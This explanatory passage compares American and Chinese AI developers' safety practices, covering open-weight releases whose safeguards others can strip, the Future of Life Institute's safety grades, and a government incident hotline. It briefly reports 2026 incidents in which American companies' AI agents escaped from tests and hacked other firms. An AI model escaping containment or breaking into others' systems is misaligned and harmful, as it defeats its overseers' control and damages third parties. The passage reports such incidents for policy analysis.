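Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and are less careful in this respect than OpenAI or Anthropic, although some American companies have published weights too.

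It is harder to compare how carefully the two countries' developers train and test their models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades and Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. The index relied heavily on what companies had published about their safety work, so a company that published little would score badly even if it did more in private. The index also predates the incidents of 2026, in which American companies' AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other firms.

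The public learned about those escapes partly because American companies and outside investigators reported them. If there are fewer such reports from China, its developers may have had fewer accidents, built weaker agents, or not disclosed their accidents. The incident hotline between the two governments could help distinguish these explanations, but only if both sides use it to report their own accidents.
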